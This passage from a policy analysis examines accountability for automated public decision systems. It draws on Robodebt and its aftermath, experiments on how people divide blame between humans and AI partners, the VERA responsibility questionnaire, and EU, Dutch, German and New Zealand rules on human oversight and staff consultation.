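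The department dealt with other warnings one at a time. Some members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those people's debts and kept using the method on everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In August 2018 a law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and the department never asked for a final version. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers prepared a critical report that the government never formally received.

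All three of Hood's strategies appear in the Robodebt case. Ministers attacked critics in the media, and officials called averaging a last resort although it was the usual result. Campbell passed Taylor's complaint down the hierarchy. The procedure made each person responsible for disproving the debt, so the department could blame a wrong result on their failure to supply payslips. Vendor terms played little part, because officials had devised the scheme themselves. An Australian parliamentary committee used Robodebt as a case study of failure in choosing and designing a policy, but its example of risk-sharing in contracts was computer outages at the tax office.

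The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaged figures could not prove a debt. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

Robodebt failed even on the terms of the government that adopted it. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion up to 2021–22 but achieved about A$406 million. Setting up, running and winding down the scheme cost about A$971 million, leaving a net loss of A$565 million. That figure covers only the government's costs, not the distress of the people it pursued.

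Some of those involved misunderstood the law, so diverging interests do not explain everything. The officials who first proposed averaging were not lawyers, and they misread a provision that allowed it only in specific circumstances. The commission could not conclude that two of them had meant to mislead Cabinet. The Australian Public Service Commission described experienced officials so intent on delivering savings that they became "blinkered" to the risks. Conflicts of interest usually work this way. Officials can believe what they tell a minister without having examined it, because the answer might have meant losing the savings they had promised.

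### What happened to the officials

In July 2023 the royal commission referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter. The Public Service Commission then investigated, and in September 2024 The New Daily (2024) reported that the investigation had found 12 breaches of the code of conduct by Campbell and 13 by Renée Leon, who succeeded her at Human Services. One of the officials investigated had their salary reduced, but there was no framework for punishing people who had already left the public service, so leaving was a fairly effective way to avoid the consequences.

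The National Anti-Corruption Commission received referrals about six people, including Campbell and Morrison. It first declined to investigate them, and more than 1,200 people complained. Its head, Paul Brereton, had declared a conflict of interest concerning one of the six, which told colleagues about the conflict but did not remove it. *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) focused on what he did after that declaration. According to The Nightly, the commission accepted that he had misjudged how far he needed to stay out of the decision.

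A deputy commissioner led a new investigation from April 2025. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

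The royal commission had referred Morrison for allowing Cabinet to be misled. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the new report as clearing him of that allegation. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek announced that every investigation arising from the royal commission was now complete and that the government would publish the sealed chapter.

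Both corruption findings concern officials who deceived other officials. Neither covers the choice of a method whose figures had differed from manual calculation in 95% of cases, or the failure to read all of Taylor's email. A body that looks for corruption will naturally find lies, and it has less to say about a manager who sincerely believed an optimistic forecast. The most severe penalty for that kind of failure among current officials seems to have been the pay cut.

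The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended measures that would bring the two accounts closer together. The agency would consult front-line staff while designing new programmes, document the assumptions behind promised savings, and have its senior managers spend some time in front-line jobs. Managers who have explained debts to callers will find it harder to leave that work out of their calculations.

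### The case for the adopters

Managers are sometimes right when their staff are wrong. The old student grants office in the Netherlands gave a girl less money because she could sew, and most of the American judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm. An adopter who compares thousands of decisions can see unfairness that no individual caseworker would notice in her own files. Consistency is convenient for managers, but it also benefits the people affected by the decisions.

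Backlogs also harm people. The caseworker naturally wants to give the man in front of her another ten minutes, but she doesn't see the applicants who will wait another week because of it. Suppose the system in the invented account also shortens the queue, and that this is worth 3 million euros a year to applicants. The overall result then changes from a loss of 2 million euros a year to a gain of 1 million, and the adopter was right to buy the system.

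The strongest argument is probably the democratic one, that voters elect governments and not caseworkers. Before he became prime minister, Tony Abbott said that on his first day he wanted to tell public servants how to carry out his policies, instead of relying on them to tell him. That wish is legitimate, because if staff could block every system they disliked, an election would change very little about the service people receive.

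Staff also have their own interests. Discretion gives them power, and most people would rather keep it than have to enter their reasons for using it into a computer. Some also fear losing their jobs, with good reason, since the savings an adopter expects often come from cutting their salaries. A caseworker may sincerely believe that a system is bad for clients when it is mainly bad for her.

These arguments justify many systems, but they do little to justify Robodebt. It was consistent only in applying the same faulty formula to everyone, and that formula worked only for people with steady wages. Its mandate to recover debts did not extend to money that people didn't owe. Cabinet approved the scheme without a clear description of its method, and parliament was never asked to vote on the change in the law that the scheme needed.

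An adopter can't determine whether a staff complaint is true by asking who gains from it, since she also stands to gain from her own savings forecast. She usually decides which of the two claims is checked, which is why the choice of evaluator matters so much. Taylor and her colleagues claimed that the debts were wrong, and anybody could have tested that by recalculating a sample by hand, as Human Services had done in 2014, before it sent the first letter.

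## Whom people blame when a supported decision goes wrong

Investigators took years to establish who had done what in the Robodebt scheme. Supervisors, customers and jurors usually know far less about how a mistake arose, but they still blame someone. Researchers have begun to study whom people blame with so little information, mostly by asking volunteers to judge the people in a short invented story.

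### Four experiments about a bank

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four such experiments with 1,801 people from an online panel. In each story, an employee processes loan applications at a bank with a partner, described to some participants as a colleague and to others as an AI system. The bank later finds that the team has made a mistake, but the story doesn't indicate which of the two made it.

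Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the employee and the partner. At 100 the employee was fully responsible, and at 0 the partner was. In some versions participants imagined being the employee, and in others they judged somebody else. The last two columns give the employee's average share.

| Experiment | Participants | Mistake | Employee | With a colleague | With AI |
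|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Falsified client finances, so loans were too large | Somebody else | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| 2, minor harm | | Wrong file numbers, so another team worked overtime | Somebody else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
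| 4, other person | 601 in both versions | Discriminatory lending | Somebody else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| 4, self | | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The employee's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one. (The paper's overview puts the largest gap at 14 because it gives one average as 65.59. The detailed results have 64.59, which fits the rest of the analysis.) In the first experiment, the AI system still received slightly more than half of the responsibility.

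People also disagreed more about the AI. In the version with falsified finances, answers varied about twice as much for the AI team as for two colleagues, where most answers were close to an even split.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each partner seems to act independently. In the second experiment, they also asked participants which partner had more autonomy. On a similar scale, the employee scored about 53 next to a colleague and about 71 next to an AI system. This difference statistically accounted for about 5 points of the average 12-point rise in the employee's responsibility. A threat from AI to participants' sense of worth did not explain why they took the blame. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

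The evidence that autonomy explains the gap is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Participants rated the employee's autonomy after they had divided the responsibility, so some may have described her as free because they had already blamed her. A stronger test would be to vary how much freedom the employee has in the story and measure whether the blame changes.

The stories never mention whether the human could overrule the AI. Participants seem to have assumed that the human had more freedom than the AI, which is often true on paper. That assumption would not help Carla, the clerk whose office forbade her to depart from the score, unless somebody explained the rule to the people judging her. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if the story described the human as bound by procedure. If they are right, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending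 it, because onlookers overestimate what the person at the screen could do.

All four experiments concern loans at an invented bank, and the researchers did not preregister them. The findings also differ from some earlier ones. Dong and Bocian (2024), whom Nyilasy and colleagues cite, found that people attribute responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. In the fourth experiment, the shift towards the human was about as large when people judged themselves as when they judged somebody else.

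For the question of adopters and users, the biggest limitation is that the slider had only two ends, the employee and the AI. Participants could not blame the bank that had paired the employee with the AI or the firm that had built the AI, so the results show only how people divide blame within the team.

### An AI system with a job title

Another experiment from the same year seems to have found the opposite. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines firms that describe an AI system as a member of staff. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from the consultancy Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 23% said that their organisation already listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow.

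In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the drafter was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that it was a human employee called Alex. Afterwards the managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else.

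Of the 857 managers who finished, the researchers analysed 813. In this full sample, calling the AI an employee made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The differences appeared only among managers whose own organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer, at a possible cost to themselves | 50% | 72% |
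| Accountability the manager accepted | 51 points | 42 points |
| Accountability the manager gave to the AI | 19 points | 27 points |

These managers checked less well, and more of them wanted someone else to check again. But they made up only about a quarter of the sample, which would leave roughly 60 in each of the three groups. The evidence that accountability shifted only among these managers is also weaker than the evidence on checking, and would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

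Much of the publicity left out that the differences across the whole sample were insignificant. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* presents the fall in accountability, and an 18% drop in errors found, as if they applied to managers in general. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, is more careful and reports the insignificant result.

### How both results can hold

Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two descriptions of the same AI, so their findings don't contradict each other. A loan officer can be blamed more when she works with an AI system than when she works with a colleague, and also feel less accountable once her bank gives the system a name and a job description.

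It does not fully reconcile the results, because Wiles and colleagues also had a group with a human employee. Among managers accustomed to AI agents on the chart, those supervising the human accepted about 57 points, and those supervising ALEX-3 accepted 42. An AI partner lowered the human's share in this study but raised it at the invented bank.

Several things could explain this. The managers were supervising a subordinate's draft, whereas the loan officers were sharing a task. An audit had already found a mistake at the bank, but nobody had yet complained about the managers' documents. The managers could also give points to their team, which presumably included Alex, and they came from organisations that had taught them to think of software as staff. No experiment has separated these explanations, so it would be rash to tell an employer that AI makes its staff feel either more or less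 responsible.

### Delegating to a machine

In both of these experiments, the human was given an AI partner or subordinate. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) instead studied people who could choose whether to rely on a machine. In 2019, 149 participants at a German university solved ten picture puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the substitute was another person, and for others it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room.

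The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and had to set the amounts in advance for success and failure, with and without delegation.

After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received an average reward of €0.85, and people who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to another person made almost no difference, at €0.83 compared with €0.73. People therefore seemed to be judged less harshly for a bad result if they had delegated to a machine, but not if they had delegated to a person. However, Feier and colleagues did not test whether the two gaps differed from each other, and finding that only one was significant does not prove that they did. After a success, delegating to either a machine or a person did not reduce the decision-maker's reward.

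Participants did not seem to exploit this leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate, and doubting your own performance is a good reason to do so.

The person who delegated to the algorithm is a little like an adopter, and the loan officer with an AI partner is a little like the caseworker. If both patterns held in real organisations, people would blame whoever chose the machine less than whoever had to work with it. That would be close to the reverse of how blame should fall according to the argument from control. But this is a guess from experiments that differ in almost everything else, and nobody in the puzzle experiment had to work with an algorithm that somebody else had picked.

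### Doctors before mock juries

In American malpractice cases, a jury usually decides whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would. Some legal scholars feared that doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI system would lose such cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

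In the story, a doctor treating Ella for ovarian cancer consults the hospital's AI system. Depending on the version, the system recommends the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms Ella in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose Ella received | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
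|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Respondents rated the doctor lowest for rejecting standard advice. That doctor had departed from both the AI and normal practice, but comparing rows in which Ella received the same dose separates the two effects. Among American adults, the AI's agreement raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose. German doctors gave it most weight when the dose was unusual, rating the decision 6.07 if the AI had recommended it and 5.31 if it had not. The German public gave it less weight, particularly when the dose was unusual.

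When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting it or rejecting it made no clear difference in any group. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two equivalent. That is generous for the German doctors, whose data still allow a difference of up to 0.67 points, nearly as large as the one between accepting and rejecting standard advice.

Experiments on radiologists also suggest that disagreeing with a machine is risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, who saw a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong softened this judgement, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

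A later experiment varied how many times the radiologist read a brain scan. An AI system flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single reading and 53% after two. The second reading did not help the patient, so the jurors were apparently giving the radiologist credit for being careful. They would probably judge Anna, who signed without opening the file, more harshly than Ben, who read it and found nothing.

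A radiologist can get this protection only if the hospital allows time for a second reading, and a caseworker with 12 minutes a file has no time for one. If jurors' dislike of disagreement with a machine extends to casework, the caseworker has another reason to accept doubtful advice.

### Being blamed and being punished

A lower rating from a mock juror, such as 4.74 instead of 5.45, is a long way from an order to pay damages. Every average in Ella's case lies above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on the whole thought that even the least popular decision was one a careful doctor might make. Real jurors also hear opposing experts and have to agree with one another, and many disputes never reach them. Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study instead.

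Feier and colleagues came closest to measuring a sanction, because their participants could take real money from somebody, but the most anyone could lose was €4.

Whether a small shift in opinion affects an employee depends on the rule for sanctioning mistakes. If a bank disciplines an employee only when she bears more than half of the responsibility, the shift in the third bank experiment would lead to discipline. Replacing the colleague with an AI system there raised the responsibility assigned to the employee from 48.5 to 58.9. In the first experiment, the rise from 40.8 to 47.8 would leave her below the threshold. If the bank instead disciplines whoever signed the form, opinions about responsibility don't affect the outcome.

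Sanctions do not always fall on the people at fault. Subpostmasters paid for Horizon shortfalls that were not their fault, and some Robodebt officials whom investigators found at fault had already left the public service and faced no sanctions.

Wiles and colleagues describe a version of this inside firms, which they call an accountability wedge. One manager told them that when their AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". But a firm cannot discipline software, so the manager who approved the document is still the one it can punish. The managers who gave ALEX-3 more of the accountability had checked less carefully, but they were as exposed to punishment as before.

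### The experiment nobody ran

None of these experiments varied who had chosen the system. At the invented bank, the employer always formed the team. In Ella's case, the hospital had always already adopted the AI, and Tacconelli and colleagues leave open whether it should have. In the puzzle experiment, the person on trial always made the choice.

Wiles and colleagues came nearest to testing the effect of who chose the system, apparently without meaning to. Managers in the "tool" group read that they had used the AI themselves, while managers in the "employee" group read that ALEX-3 had been assigned to their team. The groups therefore differed both in what the AI was called and in who had chosen it. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that managers tend to assume their organisation would not assign them a bad AI employee. If that is why the "employee" group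 checked less, the cause may be who chose the system rather than what it was called. When these managers divided 100 points of accountability, they could assign some to leadership, but the comparison group gave it only about 4. The story gave them no particular reason to blame leadership.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Every participant would read that a caseworker relied on a wrong score and refused a qualified man a place on a course. In half of the versions, the caseworker would have picked the scoring system herself, and in the other half, the agency head would have picked it without asking the staff. The man's file would contain either payslips that contradicted the score or only the system's summary. The system's name, the mistake and the harm would be the same in every version.

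Participants would rate the caseworker, the agency head and the developer separately from 0 to 100, so that blaming one would not automatically reduce the blame on another. In the bank experiments, answers about AI teams mostly had a standard deviation of about 23 points. With that much variation, about 130 people per version would give the usual 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between two versions. Testing whether the choice of system changes ratings by 8 points more when the file holds no payslips would require about 260 people per version, or 1,040 across the four versions.

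If people judge by control, they should blame the caseworker least when the agency head chose the system and the file gave no sign of the error. They should also blame the agency head more when she chose the system than when the caseworker did. If the caseworker's blame rating barely changes between versions, people are probably blaming the caseworker for signing the decision. To test whether people blame the agency head less because she relied on a machine, researchers would need to tell some participants that she had hired a human assessor who made the same mistake.

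This would still measure opinions. To get closer to actual sanctions, researchers could give the same files to supervisors who discipline staff and ask them to choose between a formal warning, extra training and no action. Disciplinary records from before and after an agency introduced such a system would be even better evidence, because they would show whom supervisors punished.

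## Matching duties to powers

Before it launches a system, an agency can decide who will answer for which results and give those people the means to affect them, instead of waiting to see from its disciplinary records whom it punishes. Most remedies give power over a result to the people who must answer for it, and hold everyone with that power accountable for how they use it.

Adensamer and colleagues write that responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making. This half of the rule protects the caseworker, but an office could follow it by never blaming her for the system's errors and might still leave the man from the warehouse with nobody to call to account. The other half is that the people who chose the system, set the cut-off score and decided how many files she gets must answer for those decisions. If an office followed only that half, the agency head might have to answer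 to an auditor for the unreadable code while a supervisor still put a note on the caseworker's file for the same mistake.

An office can correct a mismatch between duties and powers by changing either one. If caseworkers are responsible for records they can't edit, the office can let them edit the records or make the data team responsible instead.

### Five blocks of questions, six warnings

To help organisations find such mismatches, Adensamer and colleagues built VERA, an online questionnaire, with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. It accompanies guidelines for employers and works councils, the bodies that staff elect to represent them. The user fills in five blocks:

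1. The names of all the people and groups involved with the system. These names, plus "nobody", are the possible answers to the questions that follow.
2. Who does each task: deciding whether to have the system, fitting it into the organisation's work, developing it, using it, keeping it secure, managing the data and evaluating it.
3. Who has to solve the problem and bear the consequences if the system misses its targets, fits badly into the work or suffers a security breach, if somebody makes a data protection complaint, or if staff use the system wrongly.
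4. Who has the authority to halt the system, change how staff use it, correct the data and order security measures.
5. Which channels for messages and complaints exist between these people.

VERA then compares the answers and displays up to six kinds of warning:

- Nobody does a necessary task.
- The evaluator has other tasks too, and so may be judging their own work.
- Somebody answers for an area in which they have no task.
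- Nobody answers for a certain kind of problem.
- Somebody answers for an area that they have no authority to change.
- Groups that need to communicate have no channel for it.

Suppose a benefits office is about to introduce a score that tells caseworkers which claims to examine closely. A manager enters these answers:

| Area | Who does it | Who answers for problems | Who can change it | Warning |
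|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of system and its targets | Agency head | Caseworkers | Agency head | Answers without a task, and without authority |
| Fit with daily work | Project team | Project team | Project team | None |
| Development | Vendor | No question | No question | None |
| Daily use | Caseworkers | Caseworkers | Project team | Answers without authority |
| Data | Nobody | Nobody | IT unit | Nobody does the task, and nobody answers |
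| Security | IT unit | IT unit | IT unit | None |
| Evaluation | Project team | No question | No question | Evaluator has another task |

The manager also records that caseworkers have no channel to the project team, so all six kinds of warning appear. Some repairs are simple. Adding one line to a job description would make the IT unit responsible for the data and fill a responsibility vacuum. Hiring an outside evaluator would cost more. The top row is probably the hardest to repair, because the agency head would have to take back a risk that she has passed to her staff.

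VERA can't find every problem. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?*, apply it to an invented recruitment firm. The warnings show, for example, that one of the firm's owners would evaluate a system whose data and security she manages. The firm had also set up a working group for this project, which filled in the questionnaire, but the warnings don't show how that group fits into the firm's own chain of responsibility.

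A more serious limit is that the questionnaire covers only formal authority. If the manager gave caseworkers the right to change how they use the score, the warning in that row would disappear, even if they had only 12 minutes per file. The block of questions on channels has the same weakness. Colleen Taylor, the Robodebt compliance officer, had a channel because she could email the head of her department, but using it achieved nothing.

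There is also no evidence yet of how VERA affects organisations that use it. Adensamer and colleagues planned to test it in case studies but shelved them because of the pandemic. Instead, they discussed it with academics and with representatives of Austrian employers and employees. These discussions can show whether VERA's questions make sense, but not whether an office that answers them treats its caseworkers better.

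The mapping might even leave caseworkers worse off. Before it, a caseworker could argue that nobody had told her to look for missing employment codes. Once a manager has entered her name next to "data", a supervisor can use the printout to blame her when they are missing. VERA would display a warning if she had no authority to correct the data, but the manager could clear the warning by giving her an edit button, even if she had no time to use it.

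This is a good reason not to let the adopter fill in the questionnaire alone. Caseworkers could complete it separately, and a works council could compare the two versions. If managers have entered "caseworkers" where the caseworkers have entered "nobody", the office has found a responsibility vacuum that a single version would have hidden. Doing without a map would do little to protect staff, because the caseworker's signature would still be on the letter.

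### What each remedy repairs

Naming a senior owner is one remedy for the problem of many hands. If the office records that its deputy director owns the scoring system, an auditor knows whom to question without tracing a missing code back through four organisations. The record should include former owners, because the person who bought the system may have left by the time anyone notices the fault.

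The system's owner needs the authority to halt it and must be able to use that authority in practice. An agency head who has already promised the savings will find this hard, especially if she has no other way to handle the next morning's claims. She therefore needs a manual fallback, with money set aside for it. Front-line staff could have a smaller version of this power. For example, any three caseworkers might suspend the score for one type of case, such as temp workers, until somebody has checked it. Carla, who recognised the wrong score but had to follow it, could then have helped every applicant with the same problem.

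Paying staff for time to check outputs helps keep them out of the moral crumple zone. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advises organisations to measure before launch how long a person needs to check an output, and warns about daily quotas. Checking every file would take the caseworker with 40 files a third longer than her working day, so an office that wants every file checked needs four caseworkers for every three it has now. An adopter who won't pay for the fourth can still introduce the system, but should then be responsible for the errors that nobody has time to find.

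Some of the Dutch authority's suggestions require fewer resources. An office can have staff decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then compare their decisions with it. It can also mix randomly chosen files with those the algorithm selected. If the Dutch benefits office had mixed files this way, the officials who checked high-scoring applications could not have assumed that every file was suspicious.

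Independent evaluation is meant to stop adopters from judging their own choice, but formal independence is not enough, as the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt showed. An evaluator also needs the power to choose which files to sample without asking the adopter.

An evaluator could also plant errors, which the Dutch authority calls mystery shopping. Suppose the evaluator plants 50 wrong scores, intercepts the letters before they go out, and finds that caseworkers caught 25. The true detection rate would then probably be between about 36% and 64%. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the agency can't rely on the manual check to catch nearly everything.

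Channels for staff reports address a different failure, which is that the people who see the errors can seldom correct them. Someone has to be obliged to reply to each report, preferably in writing and by a deadline. A copy should go to somebody who does not run the system, so that a report doesn't reach only the people it is about, as happened with Taylor's complaint. The Dutch authority wants organisations to adapt the algorithm in response to staff reports, but warns them not to make staff responsible for overseeing the whole process.

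The draft is less clear about what should happen to staff who make mistakes. It advises organisations not to punish someone for mistakenly overruling the algorithm, but also says that people may still face consequences for incorrect decisions. The two statements are compatible if consequences depend on how carefully the person worked. Anna would then face consequences for not opening the file, and Ben would face none.

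All of these remedies rest on the assumption that the agency should have the system. Ben Green proposes that an agency first defend that assumption by justifying in public why an algorithm is suitable for this kind of decision. If it meant to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can do what the plan requires of them. It could adopt the system only after a democratic review had approved the justification. Green is concerned about safeguards that nobody has tested, and his proposal makes the agency that wants the system responsible for testing them.

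One objection is that while an agency prepares its justification, applicants go on waiting in a queue that a good system would shorten. But a trial with 50 planted errors could run during an ordinary pilot, and a system that only sorts incoming post would need less proof than one that stops people's benefits. A better objection is that approval is only as reliable as the description it is based on. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt on the basis of a proposal that didn't mention income averaging.

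### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Many of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to people's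 health, safety or fundamental rights.

Together, the two articles follow the rule about duties and powers fairly closely. The provider must supply the means to reverse a score, and the employer must ensure that the caseworker can use them. But neither article guarantees her a minimum amount of time. A court might count time as part of "support", but an agency could claim to comply while its caseworkers handled 40 files a day.

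The Act originally made these duties apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, an agency that launches a scoring system in late 2026 has about a year before either article applies to new systems. The caseworker may have to wait even longer, because the Act as passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems already in use.

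Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, already applies. The Dutch authority's guide, published in its final version in July 2025, tries to explain what a person must contribute for a decision to fall outside the article. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) says that the guide does not settle what counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly. Several respondents to the draft asked about the guide's legal status, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), which summarizes the responses. The document is guidance, and a court can disagree with it.

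The draft is nevertheless unusually direct in saying that organisations should keep ultimate responsibility for the algorithm rather than leave it with the person who checks the output. It also suggests involving that person in the design, because managers and developers may be too far from the work to know what it requires.

The authority has applied some of this to the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst), which ran the childcare benefits model. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advice dated October 2024, it accepted that agencies may use algorithms to select people for checks without a specific law, provided that they have dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and that a person then makes a meaningful assessment. It later asked the tax office for a plan, due by 1 December 2025, to test its selection tools against the legal requirements. Five years after the parliamentary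 report on the benefits scandal, the tax office told parliament that the authority's concerns included that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

### What staff representatives can demand

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer who plans to use a high-risk system at work must first inform the workers' representatives and the workers who will be "subject to" it. This duty, which follows the same delayed timetable, clearly covers a system that ranks employees for promotion. It may not cover the caseworker, because the score she uses is about somebody else, but she could argue that she is also subject to a system that logs her overrides.

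The article requires employers to inform staff but not to consult them. Consultation rights come mainly from a 2002 EU directive on informing and consulting employees. The directive applies to companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on which threshold a country has chosen. Employers must consult staff representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. A decision to introduce a system that has staff check scores instead of assessing people themselves would seem to qualify.

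But the directive covers only organisations that carry out an economic activity, which leaves out much of government. In 2015, trade unions and employers in central government signed an agreement to give civil servants similar rights across the EU, and they asked the Commission to propose it as law. The Commission refused, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it had the right to do so. A caseworker in a government agency therefore depends mostly on national law, although she may need these rights more than a bank clerk does.

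National law can be much stronger. In Germany, a private employer needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration board, to introduce technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. Staff councils in the public sector have comparable rights over monitoring. In Poland, the log of overrides seems to have discouraged counsellors from correcting anything. These rights would let a German council negotiate over who sees such a log, but it would have less say over whether the scores are right.

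Consultation without a right of refusal may change nothing, because managers can listen to staff and then go ahead as planned. A veto would solve that problem, but it would let staff block a policy that voters had chosen.

A right to demand a test would give staff more power than consultation but less than a veto. If staff representatives claimed that a system produced wrong results, the agency would have to recalculate by hand a random sample of files, chosen by an outsider, and publish the result before launch. Ministers could still go ahead, but they would have to explain why. Under this rule, the department responsible for Robodebt would have had to publish the kind of comparison it had made privately in 2014.

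### Taking the caseworker out

An agency can also match duties to powers by removing the front-line decision-maker. It then has no front-line official to blame for a decision and must answer for its own system. *Part I Decisions and Appeals* of the UK Parliament's Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make benefit decisions in place of an official, provided that an official is responsible for operating it.

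New Zealand went further in this direction in June 2026, when Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* became law. An earlier law let the Ministry of Social Development approve automated systems only for listed matters, and the bill removed the list. The ministry defines an automated decision as one without substantial human involvement, so these systems are no longer decision support. *Modernising our processes* (2026), from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, says that the systems follow fixed rules and are not generative AI.

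A notice of 1 July in the New Zealand Gazette, the government's official journal, describes an automated system that reviews two benefits for people who look after orphaned children or children whose parents can't support them. The system continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer doesn't reply by the deadline.

The ministry's own Automated Decision-Making Standard, in New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), makes a "Business Owner" accountable for each automated process. Before launch, the ministry must assess accuracy and bias and decide who will monitor the system and with what resources. It must tell affected people who is accountable and how to challenge a decision. A human reviewer must have the power to correct the decision and to consider facts beyond those the system used.

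This improves the caseworker's position. She no longer has to defend a recommendation or sign a letter based on a calculation she couldn't check. The affected person learns who is accountable, which the man from the warehouse never did. The ministry also expects automation to reduce the burden on front-line staff and leave them more time for conversations about work.

However, the Standard contains an awkward exception. If the ministry can't remove or sufficiently reduce a system's bias, it must add substantial human involvement. The decision then no longer counts as automated, so the Standard's requirements don't apply. With the most troublesome systems, caseworkers could therefore have to catch a bias that the ministry itself had failed to remove, and no rule in the Standard would give them time to do it. Other ministry policies would still apply, but this is very close to the reliance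 on human oversight that Green criticised.

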